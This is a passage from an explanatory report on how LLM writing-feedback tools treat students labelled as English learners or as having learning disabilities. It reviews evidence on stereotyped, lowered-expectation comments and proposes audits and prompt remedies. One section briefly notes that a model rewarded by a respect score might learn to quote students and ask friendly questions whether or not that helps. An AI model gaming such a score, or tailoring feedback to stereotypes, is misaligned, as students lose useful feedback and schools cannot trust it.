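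Tan and colleagues' results for other labels are evidence against a general pull towards warmth. When students were labelled as not meeting academic standards, the models used "great" and "excellent" less often than for high achievers and wrote short, disapproving comments, such as "Please fix the spelling error in 'loooked'." Low achievers surely need encouragement as much as anyone. The same models, with the same preference training, wrote cheerful feedback for students described as unmotivated or learning-disabled and brisk feedback for low achievers and English learners, so something other than general warmth must determine which students receive comforting feedback.

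The people who judge answers during preference training might cause the difference, if they prefer gentle comments for disabled students and corrections for language learners. But preference training would then only be passing on attitudes that human writing already contains.

### Does the model think it should use the label?

People rarely mention facts that don't matter, so an LLM that has learned how people communicate may treat a label as something it is meant to use. In the essay experiment, the request to address the student's needs would have encouraged this.

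Some comments read as if the model used the label simply because it had been given one. Tan and colleagues quote GPT-4o telling a student labelled as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5 told a student labelled as Hispanic that "your perspective and cultural background may shape how you view this discovery", in an essay about a rock formation on Mars. Neither ethnicity is relevant to the advice. The two explanations are hard to separate because these examples show both a tendency to use the label and a stereotype that supplies the content.

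The content of the label matters, not just its presence. When the prompt had no label, words typical of feedback to low achievers made up 10.6 percent of the counted words. That share rose by 2.4 percentage points when the prompt described a low achiever and fell by 4.3 points when it described a high achiever. If models reacted to any personal detail in the same way, both descriptions would have moved the share in the same direction. Describing a student as White had only a small effect, which also suggests that the content matters.

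Experiments on other tasks have tested whether irrelevant details change a model's answers and whether telling it to ignore them helps. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school maths problems, and the models they tested, which are now old, solved far fewer of them. Telling the models that they could ignore irrelevant information recovered some of the loss. The same year, Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 2 decide hypothetical cases, such as whether to approve a loan, for people of different ages, races and genders. It tended to favour women and Black applicants over otherwise identical White men. Telling the model to ignore demographic information, or that discrimination is illegal, reduced the difference considerably.

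These results suggest that at least part of a label's influence depends on how the model interprets the prompt, because a sentence in the prompt could reduce it. But disregarding someone's race in a yes-or-no loan decision is easier than writing ten comments without letting "learning disability" affect any of them. Asking a model to reconsider its answer is a weaker test. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT identified the bias in its own word associations after a follow-up prompt of this kind. This shows that a model can recognise a stereotype afterwards, but it doesn't show that telling the model to ignore the label at the start would have changed what it wrote.

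### Which explanation has evidence?

The explanation with the most evidence is that models learn to treat labelled students differently from human writing. Labels lower some teachers' expectations, ordinary text carries stereotyped associations, and tuned models still show those associations. But nobody in these studies traced an association from the training text to a comment on an essay. The prompt explanation rests on suggestive comments and on experiments with other tasks, but it fits them well. It also explains why a model would mention a group's supposed weakness when the essay doesn't show it, which human writing alone does not explain. It is reasonable to suspect that preference training causes the softer feedback to students with learning disabilities, but this is still conjecture. Preference training is an implausible cause of the corrections for English learners.

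One experiment could distinguish between the three explanations. It requires a model whose developers have released a version from each stage of training, as the Allen Institute for AI has done with its OLMo models. Each version would comment on the same essays with no label, with the English learner label, with the learning disability label, and with the sentence "The student takes the bus to school." Researchers would also test three requests: one for feedback that addresses the student's needs, one for comments on the essay, and one for comments with the instruction that facts about the student must not affect them. With 300 essays and three versions of the model, this would produce 10,800 sets of comments, or twice as many if the researchers repeat everything to measure chance variation.

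The base model would be the hardest version to test because it continues text instead of following requests. It would need a few sample comments in the prompt, and every other version should get the same samples to keep the comparison fair. The samples would have to cover both grammar and argument, because the base model would copy their emphasis. Teachers who did not know the students' labels could then count the corrections, praise and comments on argument in the feedback on each essay.

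If the base model showed no pattern, the result would be ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the label along with the rest of the request. Comparing the different prompt wordings would help. If the tuned versions dropped their comments on evidence only when the prompt mentioned needs, the prompt would be the main cause. If they dropped them even when told to disregard the label, the association would have to be strong enough to override a direct instruction. If the extra praise for students with learning disabilities appeared only in the version with preference training, that would be the first direct evidence for the conjecture about warmth.

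## Could such feedback widen educational inequality?

Such feedback could widen inequality, but nobody has shown that it does. A label such as "English learner" would first have to change the comments on a student's essay, and those comments would have to change the student's revisions. The revisions would then have to affect how well the student writes without help, and through that the student's grades, courses and later teachers' expectations. There is good evidence that a label can change the comments and fair evidence that comments change revisions, but the evidence for the later steps is thin. No published study seems to have followed English learners or students with learning disabilities who received different AI feedback because of their labels.

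Flawed feedback could be better than none and still be unfair, because the gap between labelled and unlabelled students can grow even while both groups improve. If a tool raised unlabelled students' writing by 0.2 standard deviations in a year and labelled students' writing by 0.1, the gap would widen by 0.1 standard deviations.

A student's label can't affect the comments if the tool never receives it, and its effect may be weaker in newer models. A teacher who read the comments first could also fix them, but Borchers (2026) found that teachers passed on about 80 percent of AI feedback unedited. When they did edit it, they often reduced explanations to short corrections, which would not restore a missing request for evidence.

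### Do comments change revisions?

Students who get LLM comments revise somewhat better than students who get none. In *Democratizing Writing Support with AI*, Bühler, Bueno and Kasneci describe a trial in which 459 tenth-graders at academic-track schools in Germany revised an essay. Those who received comments from GPT-3.5 produced revisions that were 0.19 standard deviations better than the other group's, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. There was a much larger difference in how useful students found the feedback. According to *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), they rated the comments 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the other group rated a general instruction to revise.

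It is less clear how AI comments compare with a teacher's. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found that learning performance was on average 0.25 standard deviations higher with AI feedback. The confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so AI feedback could be slightly worse than human feedback or a good deal better. AI in Education Knowledge Base's *AIEd Research Weekly Update #3* (November 2026) summarised new research in which AI feedback matched teachers' feedback on revisions, but teachers' feedback motivated students more. Weidlich (2025), in *Teacher peer or AI*, found that teachers' feedback led to the largest improvement and an LLM's to the smallest.

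*Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026), an experiment with 70 graduate students, found that AI comments were rated better than teachers' comments but did not lead to significantly better revisions. Unlike the teachers' comments, the AI's comments also varied in quality with the quality of the student's first draft. If better drafts got better comments, AI feedback could widen the gap between stronger and weaker writers, even if no student was labeled as having a learning disability or being an English learner.

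These trials cannot show the effect of deficit framing because they compared AI comments with a teacher's or with none, rather than comparing two kinds of AI comment. Bühler and colleagues provide indirect evidence from 23,650 texts that people submitted to a free German feedback tool. The conclusion improved in the next draft in 25 percent of cases where the tool gave advice about it, and spelling and punctuation improved in 23 percent of cases where the tool gave advice about them. Students seem able to use advice about content about as often as advice about spelling, though the link between advice and improvement was weak for both.

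The 1995 experiment is still the most relevant one with labelled students. In it, students with learning and writing problems made more substantial revisions when their goal was to add information. This suggests that these students would revise less substantially if a tool stopped prompting them to add information, but researchers, rather than software, set the goals in the experiment.

How a comment treats the student may matter too. In 2023, Camilla Griffiths, Lisel Murdock-Perriera and Jennifer Eberhardt studied what they call agentic feedback, which treats the student as someone who makes decisions about the writing. For example, a teacher might ask "Can you tell me more about this?" instead of correcting a sentence. They linked such feedback to teachers' expectations and to students' learning, so low expectations could plausibly affect learning through the feedback teachers give. Such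 links are hard to interpret in ordinary classrooms, because teachers may ask open questions of students who would have improved anyway.

Open-ended questions can also give students too little guidance. AI in Education Knowledge Base's *AIEd Research Weekly Update #7* (2026) reports that feedback that only prompted reflection led to the fewest revisions.

### Do better revisions make better writers?

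A student can improve a draft by following advice without learning much. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, ran a trial with 354 students in an introductory economics course at a US university. Teaching assistants commented on the students' essays, either alone or with AI suggestions that the assistants could accept, edit or reject. Average scores rose from 47 percent on the first draft to 69 percent on the final one with the suggestions, and from 50 to 67 percent without them. After adjustment, the group with AI suggestions had an advantage of half a standard deviation.

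On a later test of the same economics material, the two groups scored about the same, averaging 59 and 56 percent. Lu and colleagues suggest that revising one essay gives too little practice with each idea. Their comparison also adjusted for the quality of the final draft, which removes any learning that came from revising better and could hide a small benefit. That hidden benefit is unlikely to be large, because they estimate that a final draft scoring 5 points higher went with a test score less than half a point higher.

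The gain in the essays themselves may be somewhat inflated, because an LLM scored the drafts using the same rubrics and method that had produced the suggestions. Its judgements matched a human expert's about 85 percent of the time, which is decent, but the suggestions might have raised the scores more than they improved the essays.

In *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026) examined the lasting effects of feedback software across 33 studies. Right after using it, students had improved by 0.31 standard deviations on both surface features, such as grammar and spelling, and deeper ones, such as structure and content. At later follow-ups, the surface gain had disappeared (−0.02), while the deeper gain was 0.54.

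If that pattern is real, a label that shifts feedback from argument to grammar leaves students with gains that fade instead of gains that last. But it is odd for a gain to grow after the feedback stops, and the follow-up figures may well rest on only a few studies. The studies date from 2011 to 2024, so many of the tools were much simpler than an LLM. The effects of ChatGPT's feedback were not statistically significant, and there was little transfer to new writing tasks.

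Scherer and colleagues also found that people writing in a second language seemed to gain most, improving by 0.46 on deeper features and 0.77 on surface ones, though the surface result was only borderline significant. This is encouraging for English learners, but second-language writers are a much wider group than the children US schools classify as English learners. In one experiment that Bühler and colleagues review, university-level English learners received six weeks of feedback from either GPT-4 or a human tutor, and the two groups' learning gains did not differ significantly. No trial of LLM feedback on writing seems to have reported separate results for students with learning disabilities.

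Feedback that gives students the answer may contribute to educational inequality. AI in Education Knowledge Base's *AIEd Research Weekly Update #6* (2026) mentions research in which students did better after "reasoning-first" tutoring than after using AI that gave answers, once the support was removed. A spelling correction also gives the answer, whereas a request for evidence leaves the student to find it.

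These results allow a rough estimate of what a label might cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it halves the 0.19 benefit of LLM comments to a revision, and that a quarter of the lost benefit would have carried over to the next essay. The loss on that essay would be

0.19 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.024 standard deviations

For an average student, this loss is about one percentile, which nobody would notice. Over twenty essays, the total would be nearly half a standard deviation if the losses added up, but almost nothing if each one faded before the next essay. The case for serious long-term harm depends on the losses adding up, and no trial of AI feedback seems to have run long enough to test this.

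### From skill to grades and courses

Students who write better generally get better grades, but grades also reflect how the grader reacts to the student's English. A 2026 study by Feser and Tschisgale, included in Stanford SCALE's *Teaching*, a list of research on AI and assessment, examined 11 AI methods for scoring physics explanations. With every method, weaker writing made the odds of underestimating a student's understanding of physics 1.3 to 3.9 times as high.

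If a school uses such a scorer, correcting an English learner's verbs might raise the student's grade more than improving the argument would, but the unfairness would come from the scoring.

Labels can affect which courses students take regardless of how they write. In 2013, Dara Shifrer, Rebecca Callahan and Chandra Muller found that high school students labelled with learning disabilities completed fewer academic courses than unlabelled students, and that differences in academic preparation did not fully explain this. *Bulwark or Barrier?* (2025), a study of Texas students, notes that English learner status can bring important support but limit access to other opportunities. In *Academic Gatekeeping of English Learner-Classified Students*, Umansky and Khurana (2026) report that Texas students who left the status in eighth grade became more likely to take advanced courses. Some of these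 differences come from school rules and timetables, so better comments on essays would not change them.

### Children just either side of the English learner line

Some of the best evidence on what labels do over many years comes from children who only just get one. A child who scores slightly below the pass mark on an English test in kindergarten becomes an English learner, and a child who scores slightly above it does not, although their English is almost the same. A regression discontinuity design compares what happens to them later:

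effect of the label = average result just below the pass mark − average result just above it

Umansky's *To Be or Not to Be EL* (2016) used this method in a large California school district and found that the English learner label substantially lowered maths and English scores from grade 2 to grade 10. Carnock's *Counterproductive* (2016) adds that the gap already existed by second grade and then grew slowly.

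The harm was concentrated in English immersion classes, which served about 60 percent of the district's English learners. The label did no harm in two kinds of bilingual programme. In a third kind, which teaches English learners together with native English speakers, the pattern was closer to that in immersion classes, but it was not statistically significant. Education Week reports that Umansky blames lower expectations, stigma and restricted access to courses. These explanations are reasonable, but comparing test scores can't show how much each contributed.

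Nami Shin's thesis, *The Effects of English Language Learner Classification on Students' Educational Experience*, found quite different results in another large California district. Among 13,335 students near the pass mark, those with the label did better in English and maths in the early grades, and the two groups performed equally well later. Mitchell (2017), in *Does English-Language-Learner Classification Help or Hinder Students?*, reports Shin's explanation that the extra support helped labelled students, and that their advantage shrank because more than half had lost the label, and the support, by fifth grade. Shin also suggests that stigma motivated students to catch up, which seems more speculative because extra teaching could explain the gain by itself.

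Two careful studies in one state reached opposite conclusions about the early grades, probably because the same label leads to different treatment at different schools. Neither result applies to children who start school with very little English, who have much more to gain from language support.

Research on students who leave English learner status is similarly mixed. Umansky and Khurana examined students in 76 California districts who had passed the English test but were near the cutoff for a separate academic requirement. On average, keeping the label made no significant difference to their test scores, attendance or discipline the following year. In districts with stricter academic requirements, those who kept it did better in English language arts. Umansky and Khurana also cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent effect on achievement or graduation, but some evidence that students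 do worse right after leaving the status and better later on.

In *The impact of English Learner reclassification on high school reading*, Johnson (2020) found that leaving English learner status in eighth grade had no significant effect on later English language arts scores in a California district. Johnson could rule out a loss of more than 0.17 standard deviations or a gain of more than 0.09.

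### Learning disabilities and special education

No single cutoff score defines a learning disability, so researchers usually study the effects of special education by following students as they enter and leave it, comparing similar children, or using a change in policy. In 2002, Eric Hanushek, John Kain and Steven Rivkin found that Texas students, including those with learning disabilities, made larger gains in maths while they were in special education. In 2021, Amy Ellen Schwartz, Bryant Hopkins and Leanna Stiefel reported that New York City students with learning disabilities did better after entering special education, especially if they entered in earlier grades.

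In 2010, Paul Morgan and colleagues used survey data to match young children who received special education services with similar children who did not. They found that the services had either a negative effect or no statistically significant effect on reading and maths. However, if the children who received services were struggling in ways the survey missed, they would look worse than their matches even if the services helped.

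A policy change avoids much of that problem. Texas once pressed its school districts to keep special education to 8.5 percent of students, and many children lost their services or never got them. Briana Ballis and Katelyn Heath showed in 2021 that the affected students completed less education as a result. These were the students whose eligibility was least clear-cut, the group for whom one might expect a label to do more harm than good.

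On balance, this evidence suggests that identifying a learning disability helps students when it brings them services. It does not support hiding the disability from the school.

### A label with no services attached

Research on classifying students measures the combined effect of several changes that happen at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of feedback. An English learner may get language lessons, different classmates, a different timetable and a teacher who expects less. A student with a learning disability may get specialist teaching and extra time, but also some stigma.

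As a hypothetical example, suppose that services raise a student's achievement by 0.20 standard deviations and low expectations reduce it by 0.15. A study would find a small net benefit of 0.05 and might conclude that the label is harmless. But a feedback tool that receives the label doesn't provide the language lessons or the specialist, so it could add to the harm from low expectations without adding to the benefit from services.

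Umansky's negative result is weak evidence that deficit framing in feedback would lower test scores. The children in her study may have fallen behind because language lessons took them out of other classes, which an essay comment does not do.

### How much do low expectations matter?

Research on teachers' expectations at least partly separates the effects of expectations from those of services. In a 2005 review of 35 years of this research, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies occur in classrooms but are usually small. A teacher's expectation that is one standard deviation higher typically raises a student's achievement by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Expectations predict achievement mainly because teachers are often right about their students. The effects seem more likely to fade over the years than to accumulate.

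Jussim and Harber noted as an important exception that some studies had found much larger effects of teacher expectations among students from stigmatised groups, including Black students and students from poor families. The same might be true of English learners and students with learning disabilities, but that is an extrapolation.

Later researchers have not settled on one figure. In a 2009 synthesis of education research, John Hattie put the average effect of expectations at 0.43 standard deviations, although he combined very different kinds of study. In 2020, Nicholas Papageorge, Seth Gershenson and Kyung Min Kang used a US survey in which two teachers each predicted how far the same tenth-grader would go in education. Where the teachers disagreed, at least one of them was wrong, which helps separate the influence of an expectation from its accuracy. They estimated that a 10 percent rise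 in teachers' expectations increases the rate of college completion by about 1.2 percent, a modest effect for one student that adds up across a school system.

A feedback tool probably has less influence than a teacher, because it doesn't choose a student's seat, reading group or next maths course. But it may be more consistent. A student who has a pessimistic teacher in sixth grade may get an optimistic one in seventh, which could partly explain why expectation effects fade. If a district uses the same tool in every grade, the student gets the same treatment each year. Teachers who already rate English learners lower might also be less likely to question comments that match their own view. Nobody has tested either possibility.

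### Is flawed feedback better than none?

Many students get few comments on their writing because commenting takes so long. A teacher with 120 students who spends ten minutes on each essay needs 20 hours for one assignment. ASCD's *How effective is AI in giving writing feedback* describes teachers struggling to respond to as much writing as students need to produce. Hyland's *EFL teachers and feedback fatigue* (2025) links demand for more detailed and personal feedback to teacher exhaustion. Parents with time and good English can comment on their children's writing at home. Students without such parents, including many English learners, have the most to gain from software.

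Without an LLM's comments, these students may realistically get only a grade and a tick. Even if a label halved the 0.19 benefit that the German tenth-graders got, some benefit would remain. ASCD also summarises a 2023 meta-analysis of 20 studies in which automated feedback had a medium-sized effect.

The data on the free German tool seem to support this argument, though they don't come from an experiment. Writers whose first drafts scored lowest improved most, by about 0.39 points on a five-point scale, while the strongest drafts hardly changed. Part of this pattern is probably regression to the mean, since a draft that scores low partly through bad luck in the scoring tends to score higher next time, even without feedback.

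Free access does not guarantee equal benefit. In the same data, most of the texts came from academic secondary schools, where students improved more than those in lower secondary schools (0.083 points against 0.034), although school type made no significant difference after adjustment for other factors. Only 15.5 percent of users went through more than one round of feedback. Bühler and colleagues also cite a study of 937 German students in grades 7 to 9 in which those with lower cognitive ability were more likely to ignore the feedback. Even a tool that gives fair comments could therefore widen gaps because some students use it more.

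The argument that automated feedback is better than nothing is a good reason to give students the tool, but a poor reason to include their disability or English-learner labels in its input. A school that can afford AI comments with the label can get them without it for the same price. To justify including the label, a vendor would need to show that labelled students learn more when the tool uses it, for example because the comments are easier to read. The argument is also weaker if teachers write fewer comments once they have the software, because the automated feedback would then replace some of theirs instead of adding to it.

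### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could randomly assign English learners and students with learning disabilities to three kinds of feedback for a school year: their teachers' usual feedback, AI comments without the label, and AI comments with it. Comparing the two kinds of AI comments would show whether the label does harm. Comparing AI comments with the label to the usual feedback would test whether flawed comments are better than what students get now. Unlabelled classmates would receive either the usual feedback or AI comments, so researchers could see whether the gap between the groups changes.

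The main outcome should be how well students write an essay without help at the end of the year, and another some months later. Graders who don't know who wrote the essays would score argument and language separately. Researchers could then follow the students' grades and courses for several years. They would also need to save every comment to check how much the label changed the feedback, because if it barely did, it could hardly have changed anything else.

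Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

students. For a difference of 0.1, that is about 1,570 students per group, or about 800 if the researchers can adjust for an earlier essay that correlates at 0.7 with the final one. A few large districts could supply that many. For a loss of 0.024, the illustrative cost of a label on a single essay, it would take about 27,000 students per group without that adjustment. A short trial that finds no difference would therefore say little about whether small losses build up over the years.

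An ethics board might reasonably object to giving children comments the researchers suspect are worse. A district that already sends disability and English-learner labels to its feedback tool could avoid this problem by withholding the labels in some schools before others, in a random order, and comparing students' later essays. No child would get worse feedback than the district was already providing.

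## What can developers, schools and regulators do?

Schools can stop sending feedback tools the bare labels "learning disability" and "English learner", and describe what the student needs instead. This takes little effort and removes the cue that changed the feedback in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. It won't make the feedback good, because the models' default comments also lean towards corrections. Developers still have to specify what good feedback is, and schools have to check that they are getting it. US and EU law offer some protection, but neither was written to address feedback that fails to ask a student for evidence.

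### Leaving the label out

Vendors can delete disability and English-learner labels from their prompt templates, and districts can stop sharing those fields from their records, so that the model never receives them. Both changes cost almost nothing per student. The comments generated without labels are evidence that this works, at least for the four older models in the experiment. The remedy is partial because names, connected records and the writing itself may still hint at a student's status.

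The larger problem with deleting labels is that they sometimes trigger help the student needs. Suppose a district's tool turns on text-to-speech and shortens the comments for any student whose record mentions dyslexia. If the district deletes that field, the student gets the same long comments as everyone else and must ask for the audio each time. A student who started English last spring might lose a Spanish translation. If a student's special education plan (IEP) promises the support, the school has to provide it some other way. For such reasons, Tan and colleagues argue that deciding whether to share student information is only part of the problem, and that developers must also define how a model should respond to it.

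One solution is to withhold a student's disability or English learner label from the model that writes the comments and give it only the essay. The software that displays the comments can still read the student's record and turn on audio or larger type. These settings don't change what the comments say, so they can't remove a request for evidence. They also can't make the wording plainer, so the model needs an instruction to do that.

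### Describing the need

A description of an observed need is a better instruction than a label. These invented examples show the difference:

| Label | Observed need |
|---|---|
| The student has a learning disability. | The student reads slowly. Use short sentences and make no more than three comments. Keep the requests about evidence and reasoning. |
| The student is an English learner. | The student often leaves "-ed" off past-tense verbs. Explain this once. Define academic words such as "counterargument" when you use them. |

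A rubric helps because it gives the model the same criteria for every student in the class. Katrina Sacurom, the Texas teacher who built her own writing coach, prompts it with her rubric and specific skill goals. She told Sparks that she would never use motivation to gauge writing proficiency, because motivation can change with the topic or task. Some of a student's needs can change too, so a description of them written in September may be wrong by January.

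Sacurom's practice is an example rather than a trial, and there is little direct evidence that descriptions produce better feedback than labels. Describing 120 students at two minutes each would also take four hours, though a teacher could start with the 20 or so who need something different. Some descriptions of a student's needs are as vague as labels. "Struggles with writing", for example, signals low ability without specifying what the feedback should address. A useful description is specific enough for another teacher to check against the student's last two essays.

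### Stating the teaching approach

Developers can also tell the model how to teach. An instruction might read:

> Make three comments. At least two must be about claims, evidence or reasoning. If you correct an error, choose one that recurs. Information about how the student reads may change your wording, but not what you ask the student to do.

Models can focus on argument when told to, as they did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But they were less selective than the writing instructors. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each highlighted over 80 percent of the average essay, while instructors highlighted 43 percent. A student who sees nearly every sentence highlighted may not know where to start.

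Asking for the most important problems first may not fix this. Liu and colleagues had instructors and models rank their three most urgent comments on each essay. When two ranked comments covered overlapping sentences, their ranks matched 38.5 percent of the time, barely above the one-third expected by chance. The figure includes pairs of instructors, so experts don't agree on priorities either. A school that cares about the order of revision should specify that order.

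Writing such a prompt takes very little work, and if the vendor publishes it, teachers and parents can see what the developer intended. But a model may not follow the prompt well. The Lancaster researchers, for example, could not stop GPT-4o from over-correcting essays.

### Training on expert feedback

When instructions fail, developers can train a model on examples. A Stanford team tried both methods to produce what it calls power-affirming feedback, which treats the student as an author, uses the student's own words and pushes for deeper analysis. The opposite, power-concealing feedback, presents the teacher as the authority and may use unexplained technical terms.

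*Reframing Authority* (Tan, Mah and Demszky, 2024) presents the measure, which scores feedback comments from 0 to 1. According to the 2024 poster by Tan and colleagues, the team first interviewed 12 teachers who thought aloud while commenting on student writing. It then collected comments from 18 teachers on 300 essays and used ChatGPT to generate 400 comments on 60 essays. Two doctoral students with teaching experience judged 612 of the teachers' comments and all of ChatGPT's. The team converted these judgements into scores and trained a small language model to predict the score of a new comment.

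Better prompts modestly raised the average score of LLM comments but not the highest score. Training Llama 2 on examples produced comments that scored above the previous highest score. The team was also working on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding higher scores, in the hope of doing better than expert teachers.

The results are promising, but the score measures how a comment treats the writer, and a respectful comment can still be wrong. A model rewarded for high scores might learn to quote the student and ask friendly questions whether or not doing so helps. The poster also reports no test of whether the trained model changes its comments when a student is labeled as having a disability or as an English learner. An expert example set would need to include comments that hold these students to the full demands of the assignment, or the model could learn the same lowered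 expectations from the experts.

Developers can sometimes train a small model to give more accurate feedback, even with imperfect examples. In *Humanizing Automated Programming Feedback* (2025), researchers trained two small models on programming feedback written by students. The trained models gave more accurate feedback than the untrained versions did with a carefully designed prompt, even though some of the training examples were wrong. Mistakes in code are easier to verify than weaknesses in an argument, so training models to give feedback on essays may require better examples.

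*Closing the Loop* (2024) describes a way to train a feedback model without a large set of expert comments. A second language model simulates a student revising an essay, and the feedback model learns from how much the essay improves. This rewards comments for their results instead of their style. But a simulated student doesn't get tired after several comments or misread a tentative suggestion like "perhaps you could". If it revises more easily than a real student with dyslexia, the feedback model will learn to write comments that suit the simulated student instead of the real one.

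### Changing the format and keeping the task

In *Beyond Simplification*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present DFT-GEN, a system that makes exam questions easier to read for people with dyslexia while preserving their meaning. They interviewed 20 adults with dyslexia-related reading difficulties and consulted five specialists. A recurring theme was that readers understood the concepts but needed more time to decode dense text, and found oversimplified text patronising.

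DFT-GEN starts by replacing quotations, numbers, source labels and similar details with placeholders so the LLM can't alter them. The LLM then splits long sentences and replaces rare words where this is safe. Ordinary code restores the protected details and formats the page, for example by putting each task on its own line, splitting blocks longer than 120 characters and limiting bold type. Finally, an LLM checks that the text has kept its meaning. If the text still fails after two attempts to fix it, the system flags it for a person to review.

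Yu and colleagues tested this on 2,280 exam-style items in English and Chinese. In 93 percent of English comparisons and 64 percent of Chinese ones, an AI judge chose DFT-GEN's layouts over those the same LLM produced under other prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1 for keeping the English task intact, DFT-GEN scored 1.00 and a commercial dyslexia tool scored 0.70. In a small trial, adults with dyslexia could still answer the questions and needed less effort to read them.

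Changing only the layout preserved the task as well as rewriting did, and the content slightly better. But its overall score on the English items was much lower, 0.53 compared with 0.92. Its component scores average about 0.86 under the paper's weights, so most of the gap seems to come from penalties, probably one for leaving the wording almost unchanged. Such a penalty may be unfair to a method meant to leave the wording alone. A school could try layout changes first and rewrite only when they aren't enough.

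DFT-GEN has not been tested on feedback comments or with children, but the method would transfer easily. A tool could keep instructions such as "add evidence" and "answer this objection" and shorten the rest of the comment. The extra checks require several model calls per comment, which makes feedback slower and more expensive, though probably not by enough to matter to a school.

Another way to change the format without using a label is to let any student press "shorter", "explain more" or "read aloud". This also avoids imposing extra help, which made the children studied by Sierksma and Brummelman feel less competent.

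However, choice alone may not improve learning. In a 2014 meta-analysis of educational technology, Abbey Karich, Matthew Burns and Kathrin Maki found that giving learners control had almost no effect on average. Students who find reading hard also have the most reason to choose the fewest comments. The setting should therefore change how much the tool explains, but every version of the feedback should still include the most important request about the argument.

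### Teacher review before release

A teacher can catch a wrong correction or a patronising remark before a student sees it, but an omission is much harder to catch because the teacher doesn't see what feedback the same essay would have received without a disability or English-learner label. Borchers found that teachers pass on about 80 percent of AI feedback unedited, which suggests that adding an approval button does little to protect students.

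Software could help teachers notice what feedback omits by showing how many comments concern argument, or by displaying feedback generated without the student's disability or English-learner label next to feedback generated with it. Reviewing comments for 120 students would take four hours at two minutes an essay, far less than writing them but still a lot of time in a teacher's week. The trial by Lu and colleagues let teaching assistants edit AI suggestions, but it didn't test the effect of that review.

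The Stanford team planned a pilot in which teachers could edit, delete or accept AI comments and add their own. It intended to study how teachers worded their edits and how students revised their work. A district could do the same with its own tool, and check whether teachers have to add more comments about argument for students labelled as English learners or as having a learning disability.

Teachers want to stay involved. WIDA, a University of Wisconsin–Madison organisation that tests the English proficiency of more than two million students a year, asked educators about automated scoring and feedback before adopting either. UW–Madison's *Educators Weigh Promise, Risks of AI Scoring Tools for Writing by Multilingual Learners* describes focus groups with 16 educators, followed by a survey of 738 in 32 states. The educators liked the prospect of quick feedback but worried about losing the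 personal touch.

The educators also worried about bias against students whose writing reflects their home language and students who lack typing skills. Special education teachers pointed out that some students have trouble using a keyboard. These students may write less than they could say, so a tool could mistake a typing problem for a lack of ideas. The educators wanted WIDA to pilot any system extensively and offer a choice between human and automated scoring. Many teachers have little experience with automated scoring, so the study is better evidence of what they would need to trust a tool than of how a tool would behave.

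### An audit before buying

A school can test a product with about 200 old essays, after removing the students' names and checking that it may share them. It should use the product exactly as its teachers would, because the vendor's hidden prompt is part of what it is buying. Each essay goes through five times:

| Run | What the tool is told about the student | What the run is for |
|---|---|---|
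| 1 | Nothing | The baseline |
| 2 | Nothing | Random variation |
| 3 | English learner | The effect of that label |
| 4 | Learning disability | The effect of that label |
| 5 | Takes the bus to school | The effect of mentioning any personal fact |

If the product reads school records, the school should ask for a test version with invented students whose records differ only in the disability or English learner label. Typing the label into a chat box would not test how the product responds to a label in the records.

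Someone then shuffles the 1,000 sets of comments and removes any phrase that reveals the label. Without knowing which run produced each set, English teachers count the requests about claims, evidence, reasoning, counterarguments and organisation. They also rate how much thinking each request requires, because "add another reason" and "answer the strongest objection" would count equally if the teachers only tallied requests. Two teachers should rate the first 50 sets separately to see whether they agree. At two minutes a set, the work takes about 33 hours, which several schools could share.

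For each essay, the effect of a label is

effect = requests in the baseline run − requests in the run with the label

The difference between the two runs without a label shows how much the count varies by chance. If the differences between runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 requests, the standard error of the average difference across 200 essays is 1.5 ÷ √200, or about 0.11. The audit would then have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a true loss of 0.3 requests per essay, which is a tenth of the requests if the baseline averages three.

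Before it sees the results, the school should decide how large a loss it will accept. It should also have good teachers comment on 20 of the essays, because a tool that gives every student poor feedback would pass a test that only compares labels. Vendors can change models at any time, so the contract should require notice of any change and a repeat of the test after it.

### A worked audit of gender cues

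Schools can learn from a published study by Du and colleagues, including from its weaknesses. The researchers told six models that the writer was John, Emily or Alex, and also tested whether gendered words in the essay changed the feedback. They took 300 essays containing male words and 300 containing female ones, swapped the words using a list of 192 pairs, such as "he" and "she", and checked the results by hand.

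The researchers represented each piece of feedback as a vector, or list, of 3,072 numbers and measured the distance between two vectors as

distance = 1 − cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between them, so feedback with the same meaning should be close to 0. They then shuffled the feedback between the two groups 5,000 times. If the real distance was larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance was an unlikely explanation.

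Changing male words in an essay to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a little under 0.3 standard deviations. This included the three models whose feedback did not change with the writer's stated gender, so a product could pass a test that changes only the stated gender and still be affected by cues in the essay. Changing female words to male ones had no clear effect on any model.

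This asymmetry is puzzling, since both swaps compare a male and a female version of the same essay. The swaps may have changed more than gender. One essay was about the Seagoing Cowboys, a real programme, and the swapped version called them "Seagoing Cowgirls", an unfamiliar name that a model could react to. A school that adds hints about language background to an essay should check that it hasn't also changed the facts or the argument.

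Du and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini gave John more optional suggestions, such as "You could", and Emily more instructions, such as "Avoid overly complex sentences". But they chose these examples from feedback that already differed clearly, and the measured gap in supportive wording was small, at 28 per 100 words for John and 27.1 for Emily. Alex had the lowest rate, at 25.5.

The check for random variation also has a problem. For GPT-5 mini, feedback from two identical runs was 0.1610 apart on average, and shuffled feedback was 0.1612 apart. Two comments on the same essay should be much closer than comments on different essays, so the calculation probably compared whole groups instead of matched pairs. The paper's table also gives this tiny difference an effect size of −2.28, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. These problems don't account for the large shifts in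 Llama-3-8B, but they are a reason for a school to compare its results essay by essay and to count something teachers understand.

### US law

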